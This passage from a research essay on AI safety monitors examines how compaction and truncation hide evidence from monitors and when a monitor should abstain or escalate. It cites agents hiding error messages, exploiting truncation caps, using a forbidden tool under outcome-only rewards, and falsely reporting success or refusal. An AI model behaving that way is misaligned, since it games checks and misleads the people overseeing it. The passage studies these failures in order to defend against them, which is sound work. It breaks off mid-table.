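Woolford and Suzuki tested whether such guidance helps an agent keep to its earlier plan. They restarted one real coding session 35 times from just before its first compaction. With their own compaction method, which includes detailed guidance, the agent kept to its plan in 24 runs. Without the guidance it did so in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected only a large effect, and it involved agents rather than monitors. For a monitor, the location of the full transcript is probably the most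 useful part of the notice, if the monitor can open it.

Keeping the user's messages word for word is more promising. Woolford and Suzuki's method does this for every user message and all of the agent's visible prose, and reduces each tool call to a short signature. With Pi's ordinary model-written summary, the agent kept to its plan in 13 of 35 runs, compared with 24 under their method and 15 of 15 with no compaction. These results come from one session and measure whether a plan survived, not whether a permission did. But the same method would give a monitor the user's permissions and prohibitions in full and add little to its input, because users typically write far less than tools return.

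The compaction software has to keep whole messages. In a pilot with GPT-6.1 Terra, another compaction tool cut off the user's request without marking the cut, and in five of ten runs the agent stopped to ask the user to finish the message. A monitor can't do this when it reviews a finished session. The software also has to keep the question that a short reply such as "yes, go ahead" answers, because otherwise the monitor can't tell what the user agreed to.

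Adding correct information does not fully cancel a false statement left in a summary. When Chu planted a false approval, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs, and still did so in 42 after Chu appended the true permissions. A monitor might be similarly misled, so replacing the summary's account of permissions with the original messages would be safer than supplying both.

### Source links and independent writers

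Another remedy is to link each statement in the summary to the entry that supports it. Suppose the summary of the staging-folder session includes the statement that the user allowed the deletion, with a link to entry 8. A program can confirm that entry 8 exists and that the user wrote it. The monitor can then read the entry and see that the permission covered only staging folders.

Links are harder to maintain when a summary is built from other summaries. For this case, *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method that splits the final text into claims and gives every sentence in the earlier texts an identifier. For each claim, a model selects the relevant sentences from the texts immediately before the final one, then judges whether they support the claim. The method repeats this one level further back at a time until it reaches the original documents. Software discards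 any identifier that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation. If a claim has support at one level but not in the originals, the trail also shows where the error probably arose.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on news articles. It beat the other methods they tried, but in its more cautious setting it still missed 29% of the unsupported claims about books and 44% of those about news. A more aggressive setting missed only 14% and 10%, but about half of the claims it rejected were supported.

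Tracing claims this way can catch an invented permission but not an omitted deletion, because a summary that never mentions the deletion contains no claim to trace. The check that Min and Chen propose, which removes summary entries that have no source, has the same limitation. They examined 26,881 entries written by OpenClaw's compaction prompt and found no source for 67.7% of the open to-do items and 86.1% of the pending user requests. These figures overstate the problem because Min and Chen count only tool outputs and earlier summaries as sources, so an entry that correctly restates the user's original instructions can count as unsupported. Their agent loses nothing when the check removes such an entry, because it always keeps the original instructions, but a monitor that receives only the summary would lose the user's rules.

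The operator can also have a different model write the summary. This removes one conflict of interest, because an agent that has broken a rule would no longer write the account of its own conduct. Chu cites a study by Remedios and colleagues (2026) in which a misaligned coding agent could fabricate facts in its compaction summaries because nothing monitored them. An independent summariser could also choose what to include based on the monitor's questions instead of the agent's plans.

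An independent summariser can't fit more information into a summary of the same length, and it can still make mistakes or follow instructions planted in the transcript. Anthropic kept its summarisation prompt secret to make such attacks harder. Making a separate call with the usual compaction prompt is not enough either. OpenClaw does that, and its summaries still contained the unsupported plans that Min and Chen found. No published study appears to have compared independent summaries with the agent's own as evidence for a safety monitor.

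### Whether a summary can clear a session

A cautious operator might let a summary flag a session for review but never clear it, because two different histories can produce the same summary. A reviewer can check a suspicious statement against the original entries. But an unremarkable summary gives the reviewer nothing specific to check, and the summariser may have left out the fact that would have changed the verdict.

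The main objection to requiring the full record to clear a session is cost. Someone or something would have to read every record, so the summary would save no money. In practice, operators would not read the full records of most sessions with unremarkable summaries. Labeling those sessions "not reviewed" is more accurate than labeling them "clear", but it doesn't make them safer.

Full records are not a perfect standard either. A monitor that reads 800,000 tokens may overlook an action that a good summary would have put in front of it. What matters is how often the decisive evidence survives, and the earlier formula for residual risk shows how much this varies. Take the same monitor as before, with 90% recall and violations in 1% of sessions:

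| Share of violations whose decisive evidence survives | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| 100% (full record) | 0.10% |
| 98% (Anthropic's completeness rating) | 0.12% |
| 83% (rules kept by Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.25% |
| 9% (rules kept by GPT-5.3-Codex) | 0.92% |

The last three rows use rates that researchers measured for other purposes, and they assume that the monitor has no other source for the rules. On those assumptions, a summary as complete as Anthropic's raters found would add very little risk. A monitor relying on GPT-5.3-Codex's compacted history would barely reduce the risk from the 1% expected with no monitor.

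The rule therefore seems right for compacted histories, at least until an operator supplies the user's messages separately. It is too strict for a summary written for the monitor, if the operator has measured how often such summaries omit the decisive evidence in sessions that contain violations. Anthropic's published ratings don't establish that rate. To estimate it, reviewers would have to read some of the original sessions whose summaries raised no concerns.

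## What a gap says about the missing part

Suppose a program compares a transcript with its manifest and finds that 40 entries are missing. The monitor has less evidence than it should, so clearing the session carries a higher risk of missing a violation. The gap might also be evidence of a violation if violating sessions lose entries more often than innocent ones, which depends on why the entries went missing.

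### Three kinds of missing data

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that removed part of the data. Statisticians now use his ideas to sort missing data into three cases.

Data are "missing completely at random" if every case has the same chance of losing them, as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains. For example, a network fault might drop one log entry in a thousand at random. The fault can still remove a decisive entry, but it drops entries equally often in innocent and violating sessions, so the gap is no reason for suspicion.

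Data are "missing at random" when the chance of loss depends only on information the analyst still has. The name is confusing because the loss is systematic. For example, software that keeps only the last 20 messages removes more from long sessions than from short ones. If the manifest gives each session's length, the monitor can account for this, and the gap then provides no further evidence about what the missing messages contained.

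Data are "missing not at random" if the chance of loss depends on the missing content. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) gives the example of people with high incomes who decline to state them. In monitoring, a privacy filter that deletes any tool output containing a password would also delete evidence of password theft. An agent that crashes the logging program would remove the record of how it did so.

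The same cut can belong to different cases depending on what the software stores. For example, a cap on tool outputs cuts only those longer than the limit, so the loss depends on an output's original length. If the manifest records that length, the monitor can use it to explain the loss. Otherwise, the chance of loss depends on text the monitor doesn't have.

A loss is easy to misclassify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals with network delays as causes of answers missing completely at random, although whether a model refuses clearly depends on the question. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found inconsistent uses of the term even among statisticians.

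### How much suspicion a gap justifies

Let $p$ be the share of sessions that contain a violation, and let $g_V$ and $g_I$ be the shares of violating and innocent sessions that have a gap. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a session with a gap contains a violation is

$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{p\,g_V}{p\,g_V + (1-p)\,g_I}.$$

In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 sessions are in violation, and gaps occur in 40% of violating sessions and 20% of innocent ones. Then 400 violating sessions and 19,800 innocent ones have gaps, so the probability of a violation given a gap is 400 in 20,200, or about 2%. If gaps were equally common in both groups, that probability would stay at 1%.

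If 1 in 100 sessions contains a violation, and gaps are twice as common in those sessions as in innocent ones, a gap raises the chance of a violation from 1% to about 2%. Gaps would have to be 99 times as common in violating sessions to make a violation as likely as not. A gap alone will rarely justify a flag, though it could help an operator decide which sessions to review first.

Even the increase to 2% may have nothing to do with the gap. Suppose that 60% of violating sessions are long, compared with 20% of innocent ones, and that software removes text from 60% of long sessions and 10% of short ones, whatever they contain. This produces the same overall gap rates as before, but the comparison looks different once it separates sessions by length:

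| Sessions | Violating | Innocent | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a gap | 360 | 11,880 | 2.9% |
| Long, no gap | 240 | 7,920 | 2.9% |
| Short, with a gap | 40 | 7,920 | 0.5% |
| Short, no gap | 360 | 71,280 | 0.5% |

Among sessions of similar length, a gap makes no difference to the risk. A monitor that treated every gap as doubling the risk would overestimate it for short sessions with gaps and underestimate it for long sessions without them.

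Operators have to measure whether violating sessions are longer than others. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 477 everyday computer tasks designed to put them under pressure and found no consistent link between longer runs and deceptive reports. It compared counts without adjusting for the size of each task category, so the result is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

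### When the missing part stays unknown

If violating sessions have more gaps than innocent sessions of the same length, the loss may depend on the missing content. A monitor can't determine this from the remaining text. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) warns that conclusions from incomplete data rest on "subjective, untestable assumptions" about the missing values.

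A monitor's operator often has a better chance of recovering missing data than a clinical researcher does, because the full log may still exist. The operator can restore a random sample of truncated sessions and have people label them. At a violation rate of 1%, though, 1,000 restored sessions would contain only about ten violations, so the estimated gap rates would be rough.

When nobody can restore the missing text, the operator can still calculate the best and worst cases. Zhang and colleagues mark a run as "unavailable", never as honest, if shortening it for the judge removed at least 75% of the execution text. They exclude these runs from the deception rate, along with runs on which the judge reached no clear verdict. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 405 of 477 runs, and the judge found deception in 7 of them, or 1.7%. The rate over all 477 runs would be 1.5% if none of the 72 excluded runs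 was deceptive and 16.6% if all of them were.

The worst case is very unlikely, but the range shows which comparisons hold whatever the excluded runs contained. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a slightly higher reported rate, 2.2%, and a range of only 2.1% to 4.4%, so which of the two models deceived less often depends on the excluded runs. Claude Opus 5's rate could not have exceeded about 1%, so it deceived less often than both in any case.

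A language model probably won't make these adjustments by itself. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi had models estimate the risk of death for 500 heart patients from laboratory results in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025). Missing tests were informative because doctors order some tests only when they suspect a serious problem. Labelling the absent results "Not measured" was not enough to make the models use this information. It helped to tell them explicitly what the missing tests meant or to give them example patients, though the examples sometimes made them overconfident. For monitors, it seems safer to calculate the effect of a gap in ordinary code and give the model the result.

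### The argument for assuming the worst

Some people would go further and have the monitor assume the worst about anything missing. A well-known argument for this comes from economics. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom showed that buyers should expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

Suppose a product has a grade from 1 to 10, and the seller can prove the grade at no cost. A seller with a 10 will prove it, because buyers would otherwise assume something lower. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so sellers with a 9 will prove theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until only sellers with the lowest grade have no reason to prove their grade.

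In monitoring, the argument is that an innocent agent would have made sure the monitor received the evidence in its favour. The argument works only if the agent controls what the monitor receives, and usually it doesn't. For example, the agent had no control over the long tool outputs that pushed a customer's identity check out of the window of Im's verifier.

Suspicion is much more reasonable when the agent controls what is missing. An agent can suppress a command's error messages or write a misleading compaction summary. It could also hide a line by exploiting a cap it knows about, printing 800 characters of harmless text first so that the software cuts the line.

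The argument also assumes that the silent party has information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm the company's earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

A simplified version shows how much this matters. Score the evidence from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with all values equally likely, and let $q$ be the share of parties who have evidence to show. Those with a score above some threshold $t$ reveal it. The silent group then contains the parties with no evidence, whose average is $\tfrac12$, and those with scores below $t$, whose average is $t/2$. The threshold settles where it equals the average of the silent group:

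$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12 + q\,t\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + q\,t}.$$

If everyone has evidence, $t$ is 0 and silence implies the worst possible score. If a tenth of the parties have none, the average silent party scores 0.24. If half have none, the average rises to 0.41, not far below the overall average of 0.5. A gap is similarly weak evidence about the missing text when the pipeline often loses text for innocent reasons.

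Two other conditions often fail. Showing the evidence must have no drawbacks, but full records are expensive to read and may contain private data. Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool outputs from its classifier for security reasons, so their absence isn't evidence against any particular agent. The monitor must also know that something is missing, which it doesn't when the truncation is silent.

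### Lost evidence in court

Judges face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit loses evidence. They can tell the jury that it may presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, which lawyers call an adverse inference. Scheindlin and Orr describe this as perhaps the most common remedy for lost evidence in US federal courts.

A 2015 change to the federal rules limited when courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a court must first find that the party should have preserved the information, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that the information cannot be restored or replaced. *Amended Rule 37(e)* allows the most severe measures, including this presumption, only if the court also finds that the party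 intended to deprive its opponent of the information. If the loss was careless but harmed the other side, the court may order only what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

The committee behind the rule explained that negligence "does not logically support" the inference that the lost evidence was unfavourable, in a note quoted in Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*. A careless party may just as easily lose evidence that would have helped its case.

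Monitors could reasonably follow the same order: try to restore the record, find out who caused the loss, and only then draw a conclusion from it. But in a lawsuit the party that lost the evidence bears the consequences, whereas a monitor's suspicion would fall on the agent even though the operator's software is usually what lost the text.

Requiring intent is also too strict for a monitor that only has to estimate a probability. Accidental gaps can be more common in violating sessions, as in the example with long sessions. When they are, a gap justifies some extra suspicion if the session's length is unknown. Intent matters for the much stronger assumption that the missing part was bad.

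### Training on a partial view

When a grader's verdicts are used to train the agent, the grader's suspicion also changes how the agent behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's work and training makes the model produce more of what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only part of the work.

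In their model, $s$ is everything that happened in a session and $G(s)$ is its true value. The grader sees only $O(s)$, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about how likely each possible session $s'$ is. The session's value to the grader is the average over those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

If training treats the grader's preferences as based on a full view, it maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

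In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a grader reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, and if it hides them and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. The following values are invented. A successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4 because the user can't fix it, and skipping the installation 0. Half of all attempts fail. When the log shows no sign of an attempt, the grader thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped the step, so it values that log at −1.

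| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training would teach this agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the grader overestimates the agent's work more than it would overestimate the truly best behaviour, and the work scores higher as a result. A grader that assumed nothing bad had happened out of view would strengthen the incentive, because it would value the hidden errors at 2 on average. Training stops rewarding the agent for hiding errors only if the grader puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50% or more.

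Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose an installation always succeeds and is worth 4, but the log is empty unless the agent prints a long report, which subtracts 1 because it burdens the reader. If the grader thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the agent skipped the work, it values an empty log at 2 and the report at 3. The agent learns to print the report, although its work would be worth 4 without it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gets the grader to underestimate its work less but lowers the work's true value.

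They prove that at least one of these faults must occur if training on the partial view leads to behaviour that is not truly optimal and the truly optimal behaviour does not look best to the grader. The proof assumes that the same session always produces the same visible record, as it would under a fixed truncation rule. Their graders are people, but the proof does not depend on that, so it also covers an AI grader whose beliefs stay fixed.

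A large part of the problem is that the grader's beliefs stay fixed. Its 25% estimate might have been accurate before training, but once the agent has learned to hide every error, every silent log hides a failure. Content was at first lost for reasons unrelated to the agent's intentions, and training made the loss depend on what the missing content was. Gap rates measured before training can therefore be badly wrong afterwards.

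Lang and colleagues also tested a method that accounts for the grader's limited view and beliefs. In small simulations, it found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information to determine the right values. The method also needs an accurate description of the grader's beliefs, which is hard to obtain for a real person. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes a simpler method for cases where the grader's only disadvantage is the missing text. The reward model, which learns to predict the grader's preferences, should train only on what the grader saw. Otherwise it may learn that a hidden error is acceptable because a grader who never saw it approved the work.

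### Experiments with outcome-only rewards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the danger with language models in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. In one task, three small models answered questions using a search tool, and could also use a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Before training, they used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After training that rewarded only task success, all three used it on at least 99.7%.

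Li and colleagues write in their summary that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but in a role-playing task the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 69.0% to 30.9%. The result from the search task is still a clear case of an agent learning to exploit what its grader doesn't check.

The partial view creates the incentive to cheat, but showing the monitor the full session removes that incentive only if the monitor recognises the cheating. When a monitor read everything but received no further training, the three models still used the forbidden tool on 24.8%, 48.0% and 97.3% of questions. Use fell to zero when the monitor trained alongside the agent. It also fell to zero when the agent learned to look for deception in its own reasoning, but those agents answered fewer questions correctly without the forbidden tool (0% to 27%, compared with 38% to 47%).

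Agents can also gain from misleading reports without any special training. In one AgentDecept task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. One run reported the problem. Another made a text file with the original name, sent it, reported success, and received the higher task score.

### Penalising every truncated record

A grader could instead give a low score to anything incomplete. The best evidence on this comes from models trained to solve mathematics problems, where the software cuts off any answer that exceeds a length limit. The comparison with a faulty log is loose, because the missing text is the end of an answer that the model never finished writing.

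*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that penalising truncated answers punished sound reasoning just for being long. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 36% when these answers were left out of the training updates.

The benefit of leaving out overlong answers depends on the length limit. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), about 30% of answers initially exceeded a limit of 8,000 tokens, and leaving them out helped noticeably. At 24,000 tokens, leaving them out made almost no difference, and at 32,000, penalising them worked slightly better. In *MR. Judge* (2025), overlong answers mostly contained repetition or reasoning that never ended, and giving them no reward improved training.

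These results fit the calculation for gaps. Truncation is weak evidence of a fault when the limit is short, because many good answers get cut off, and stronger evidence when the limit is generous, because most of the answers cut off have gone wrong. The penalty can also be useful because the model can learn to write less. But an agent can't fix a logging fault, so penalising it for one would mainly teach it to avoid long tasks or, as in the overjustification example, to fill the record with reassurance.

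Leaving truncated sessions out of training avoids that problem, but training would then discourage violations only in complete records, so the remaining violations could increasingly coincide with gaps. If the full logs still exist, the operator can reduce this risk by restoring a random sample of the truncated sessions and grading those too.

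## When to abstain and when to escalate

A gap in a transcript rarely justifies a flag, but it can leave a monitor without enough evidence to clear the session. If the manifest for the staging-folder session shows that entry 140 is missing, the monitor can't determine whether the deletion was harmless. It should report that it can't tell, and the operator's software should look for the entry. Investigating every gap would take a lot of work, so the operator has to weigh that work against the harm an error could do.

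### Abstention and escalation

Abstaining means reporting that the record does not settle the question, which is different from having low confidence. A monitor can be unsure about a complete record because the rule is vague or the code is hard to follow, and a better model might resolve such a case. It can also be very confident about a truncated record because the remaining text looks normal.

Abstaining is also different from refusing. A model refuses when it declines the task itself, for example because the transcript contains malicious code that its developers trained it not to discuss. It may refuse even when the transcript contains enough information to make a judgment.

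A monitor that adds a caveat to a clear verdict has still cleared the session. If it writes "no violation found, although some outputs may be missing", software that sorts sessions by verdict will file the session as cleared, and probably nobody will read the caveat.

Escalation happens after a monitor abstains, when the operator's software passes the case to a better-equipped reviewer. If no action follows the abstention, only the session's label changes.

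*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents decline tasks they shouldn't carry out. It counted an abstention only if the agent explicitly refused or asked for clarification. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took no harmful action but never reported a problem, so the user had nothing to act on. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. A monitor that approves an action and adds its doubts afterwards makes a similar mistake, because the action may have finished before anyone reads them.

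### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify its input. Let $q$ be the probability that a session contains a violation, given the record. In the simplest version, every error costs 1 and every referral costs $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which for a monitor becomes:

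- clear the session if $q < c$
- refer it if $c \le q \le 1 - c$
- flag it if $q > 1 - c$

The penalty for a referral has to be less than half the penalty for a wrong label. Otherwise, referring would never be better than choosing the likelier of two labels, which is wrong at most half the time.

For a monitor, a miss usually costs much more than a false alarm. If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, clearing the session has an expected cost of $qM$ and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-q)F$. Referral is the cheapest option when

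$$\frac{c}{M} < q < 1 - \frac{c}{F}.$$

Suppose a missed violation carries a loss of 1,000, each review carries a loss of 5, and a review always finds a violation if there is one. The monitor should then refer an unflagged session for review when its residual risk exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The table applies this threshold to the two cases from the earlier residual-risk calculation.

| Decisive evidence | Residual risk | Expected cost of clearing | Cost of review | Decision |
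|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in every violation | 0.10% | 1.0 | 5 | Clear |
| Hidden in half of violations | 0.55% | 5.5 | 5 | Refer |

The second decision is very close. If 0.9% of sessions contained a violation instead of 1%, the residual risk would fall just below 0.5%, so the monitor should clear the session, but operators rarely know the violation rate that precisely.

If reviewers find only a share $h$ of the violations they receive, the threshold rises to $c/(hM)$. If they find 90%, the threshold is 0.556%, slightly above the risk of the half-visible session.

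The residual risk needed to justify a referral rises much further if the reviewer receives the same truncated transcript as the monitor. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 550 violations, and the decisive evidence was missing from the record in 500 of them. Even a perfect reviewer could find only the other 50, or about 9%, so a referral without more evidence would not be worthwhile until the residual risk reached 5.5%.

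Chow's rule also assumes that $q$ is a true probability. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class works better. Silent truncation causes this kind of error because a monitor that doesn't know about the gap will estimate $q$ as if it had the full record.

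### Coverage and error

If an operator can't quantify the harm of a miss, they can instead choose the monitor's coverage, which is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. Selective error is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. An operator has to consider both, because a monitor can nearly always lower its selective error by deciding fewer cases.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), judges read evidence about 300 factual claims and could answer "not enough information". A small model gave verdicts on 203 claims and got 25% of them wrong, while a larger model from the same family gave verdicts on 146 and got 19% wrong. The smaller model was still right about more claims overall, 186 compared with 156.

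*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, when a monitor must decide a fixed share of cases itself, the best policy is to decide those with the lowest expected error and refer the rest. If reviewers have time for 50 sessions a day, the monitor should therefore send them the 50 with the highest expected error.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set a confidence threshold that keeps a model judge's error rate below a chosen limit. The judges decided which of two texts was better, and a verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority of human readers. The method uses a small set of cases that people have already labelled, 500 in the main experiment. It starts with the strictest threshold and calculates how often the judge's verdicts above that threshold disagree with the human labels, adding a margin for the small sample. It then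 keeps lowering the threshold as long as this figure stays within the limit.

On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Jung and colleagues also arranged the judges in a cascade, which passes a case to a more expensive model if the cheaper one isn't confident enough. On real chatbot conversations, the cascade decided 79.1% of cases with over 80% agreement, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions.

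This method would help a safety monitor with cases that are hard to judge, but it has two weaknesses when text is missing. First, the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones. If the operator sets the threshold on complete transcripts and a logging change later shortens them, the error can rise while the monitor's confidence stays the same. Second, every judge in the cascade reads the same input, so escalating even to the last and most expensive judge does not recover a missing entry.

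Violations are also rare, so 500 labelled sessions would be too few to verify a risk as low as the one in the example. To show with 95% confidence that cleared sessions have a risk below 0.5%, reviewers would have to check about 600 of them and find no violation.

### Whether models abstain when they should

*The Oversight Gap* provides the closest evidence on safety monitors. In its experiment, models abstained on only 12.6% of the cases that could not be decided from any single transcript. Research on fact-checking, question answering and AI agents also suggests that models abstain too rarely when evidence is missing.

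Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by removing the relevant evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. They ran two single judges and two procedures in which some roles proposed quotations and another checked them. Each of the four still gave a verdict on between 21 and 43 of the 300 claims, or 7% to 14%. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the four rejected it by quoting an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365.

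Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference label, perhaps because the models remembered the facts or because a passage happened to be relevant. A monitor has no memory of the session it is judging, but its unsupported verdicts could score even higher. If 99% of sessions are innocent, a monitor that clears every truncated session will be correct on about 99% of them, and its overall accuracy would not reveal that it does this.

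The larger judge gave verdicts without evidence on about half as many claims as the smaller one, but it also answered "not enough information" more often when the evidence was there (151 claims compared with 93). For example, it rejected a news passage as support for a claim about two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque because the passage didn't name them. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that their models differed in how readily they gave a verdict, and did not distinguish sufficient from insufficient evidence. These were small open-weight models with reasoning switched off, so stronger monitors may do better.

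AgentAbstain measures whether agents can tell when to act and when to decline. It has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, which makes one task right to carry out and the other right to decline. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The 17 models tested scored between 33.0% and 59.5%. On average, they correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those they should have declined.

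The models averaged 61% when their tools were missing or broken, but 40% when the information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool result. Liu and colleagues tested agents carrying out tasks rather than monitors, and their tests predate today's leading models. But if agents often ignore a visible sign of trouble, adding a truncation marker to a monitor's input may not be enough to make it abstain.

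Supplying text can also discourage abstention, even if the text doesn't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions with and without retrieved documents. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 84.1%. With them, the rates fell to 18.6% and 52%, although the documents often contained too little information to answer the question. These models are old, but the result is a reason to worry that monitors will abstain too rarely on long truncated transcripts, which still contain plenty of text.

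Joren and colleagues had a second model judge whether the documents contained enough information, and combined that judgment with the first model's confidence. Among the questions the first model answered, this increased the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. The best checker agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

However, a sufficiency checker would miss some truncated transcripts, because Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. For example, a directory listing that has lost its last line can support the plausible answer that the folder holds only temporary files. The checker would therefore also need the results of the manifest check.

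### Verdicts that judges rarely use

An operator can't solve the problem just by adding an "undecided" option. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judge models the options "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough information". The prompt defined "conflicting" in detail, included three examples of it, and forbade the judges to pick one side in such cases. The judges still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21.3% to 48.0% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. They did so at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient.

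Two of the judges often recognised the conflict when asked about it in a fresh conversation. They reported that the evidence pointed both ways for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which taking a side was correct. No one has independently checked the dataset's labels for conflicting claims, so the exact rates are uncertain.

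This suggests that monitors would work better if one call checked only whether the record contains the evidence the rule requires, and ordinary code withheld a "clear" verdict when it doesn't. The monitor then couldn't return "clear" after finding that evidence was missing. Nobody appears to have tested this on truncated transcripts.

How a monitor should escalate also depends on whether its evidence is insufficient or conflicting. If a message is missing, restoring it may settle the case. If the user allowed a deletion in one message and seemed to forbid it in another, the monitor already has the relevant evidence, and the case needs a more capable reviewer or clarification from the user.

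### Scores from safety monitors

In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research tested how consistently 16 models score the severity of an agent's violations. The models acted as safety monitors and rated 2,904 coding sessions on a scale from 1 to 10. They received complete transcripts and had to give a score, so the study doesn't measure abstention.

The models had different biases. In one session, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran a full production pipeline, making changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score for this session was 8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. An operator who escalated every session with a score of at least 7 would send this one to a reviewer when using GPT-5.5, but not when using either Claude model. The reference scores came from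 a set of models that knew which violation the researchers had inserted. Apollo's staff agreed with these scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked, but the scores may still have some bias.

An operator can't compare a severity score with Chow's threshold, because the score isn't a probability. They would first have to label a sample of sessions and calculate how often each score corresponds to a real violation, separately for complete and truncated transcripts.

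Averaging scores from models made by different companies worked better than running one model several times, because repeated answers share the same bias. This favours escalating to a monitor from another company over running the first one again. Agreement between the two would still not be evidence about the missing text, since neither received it.

### The order of responses

An operator should first try the steps that supply new evidence:

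1. Fetch the missing records from the original log. If the log has lost them too, another system may have recorded the same event, as the storage service would have recorded the deletion.
2. Run the monitor again on the restored record and discard its first verdict.
3. Hold any action that nobody can undo. A monitor that approves actions in advance should start the hold as soon as the gap appears, and keep it in place during the other steps.
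4. Ask a stronger model if the necessary evidence is present but hard to interpret.
5. Ask a person, and tell them what is missing and which question it leaves open.

Restoring records often leads to a lower expected loss than a review. In the example, restoring the record lowers the expected loss of clearing a half-visible session from 5.5 to about 1. Restoring it and rerunning the monitor is therefore better than a perfect review if the two steps together add less than about 4 to the loss.

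A stronger model is not always more cautious. Joren and colleagues found that larger models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient, while Pavlíček and colleagues found the larger judge more reluctant. Operators would have to test the models they use. Reading the same input more carefully can also make some errors more common. For example, the second stage of auto mode's classifier increased misses.

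Referral to a person comes last because people's time is scarce and their checks are often poor. Before auto mode, Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic says constant prompts lead people to stop paying attention. In Anthropic's later study, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers in the cost example were equally unreliable, a referral would not be worthwhile below a residual risk of 3.7%. Dedicated reviewers who have the restored record and a specific question to answer should do better than users clicking through prompts.

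### Allowing or blocking by default

Sometimes none of these steps produces a verdict in time, so the software needs a default. Engineers call a check "fail-open" if work continues when the check fails, and "fail-closed" if work stops. The consequences of each depend on when the monitor acts.

| Monitor | Default of allowing | Default of blocking |
|---|---|---|
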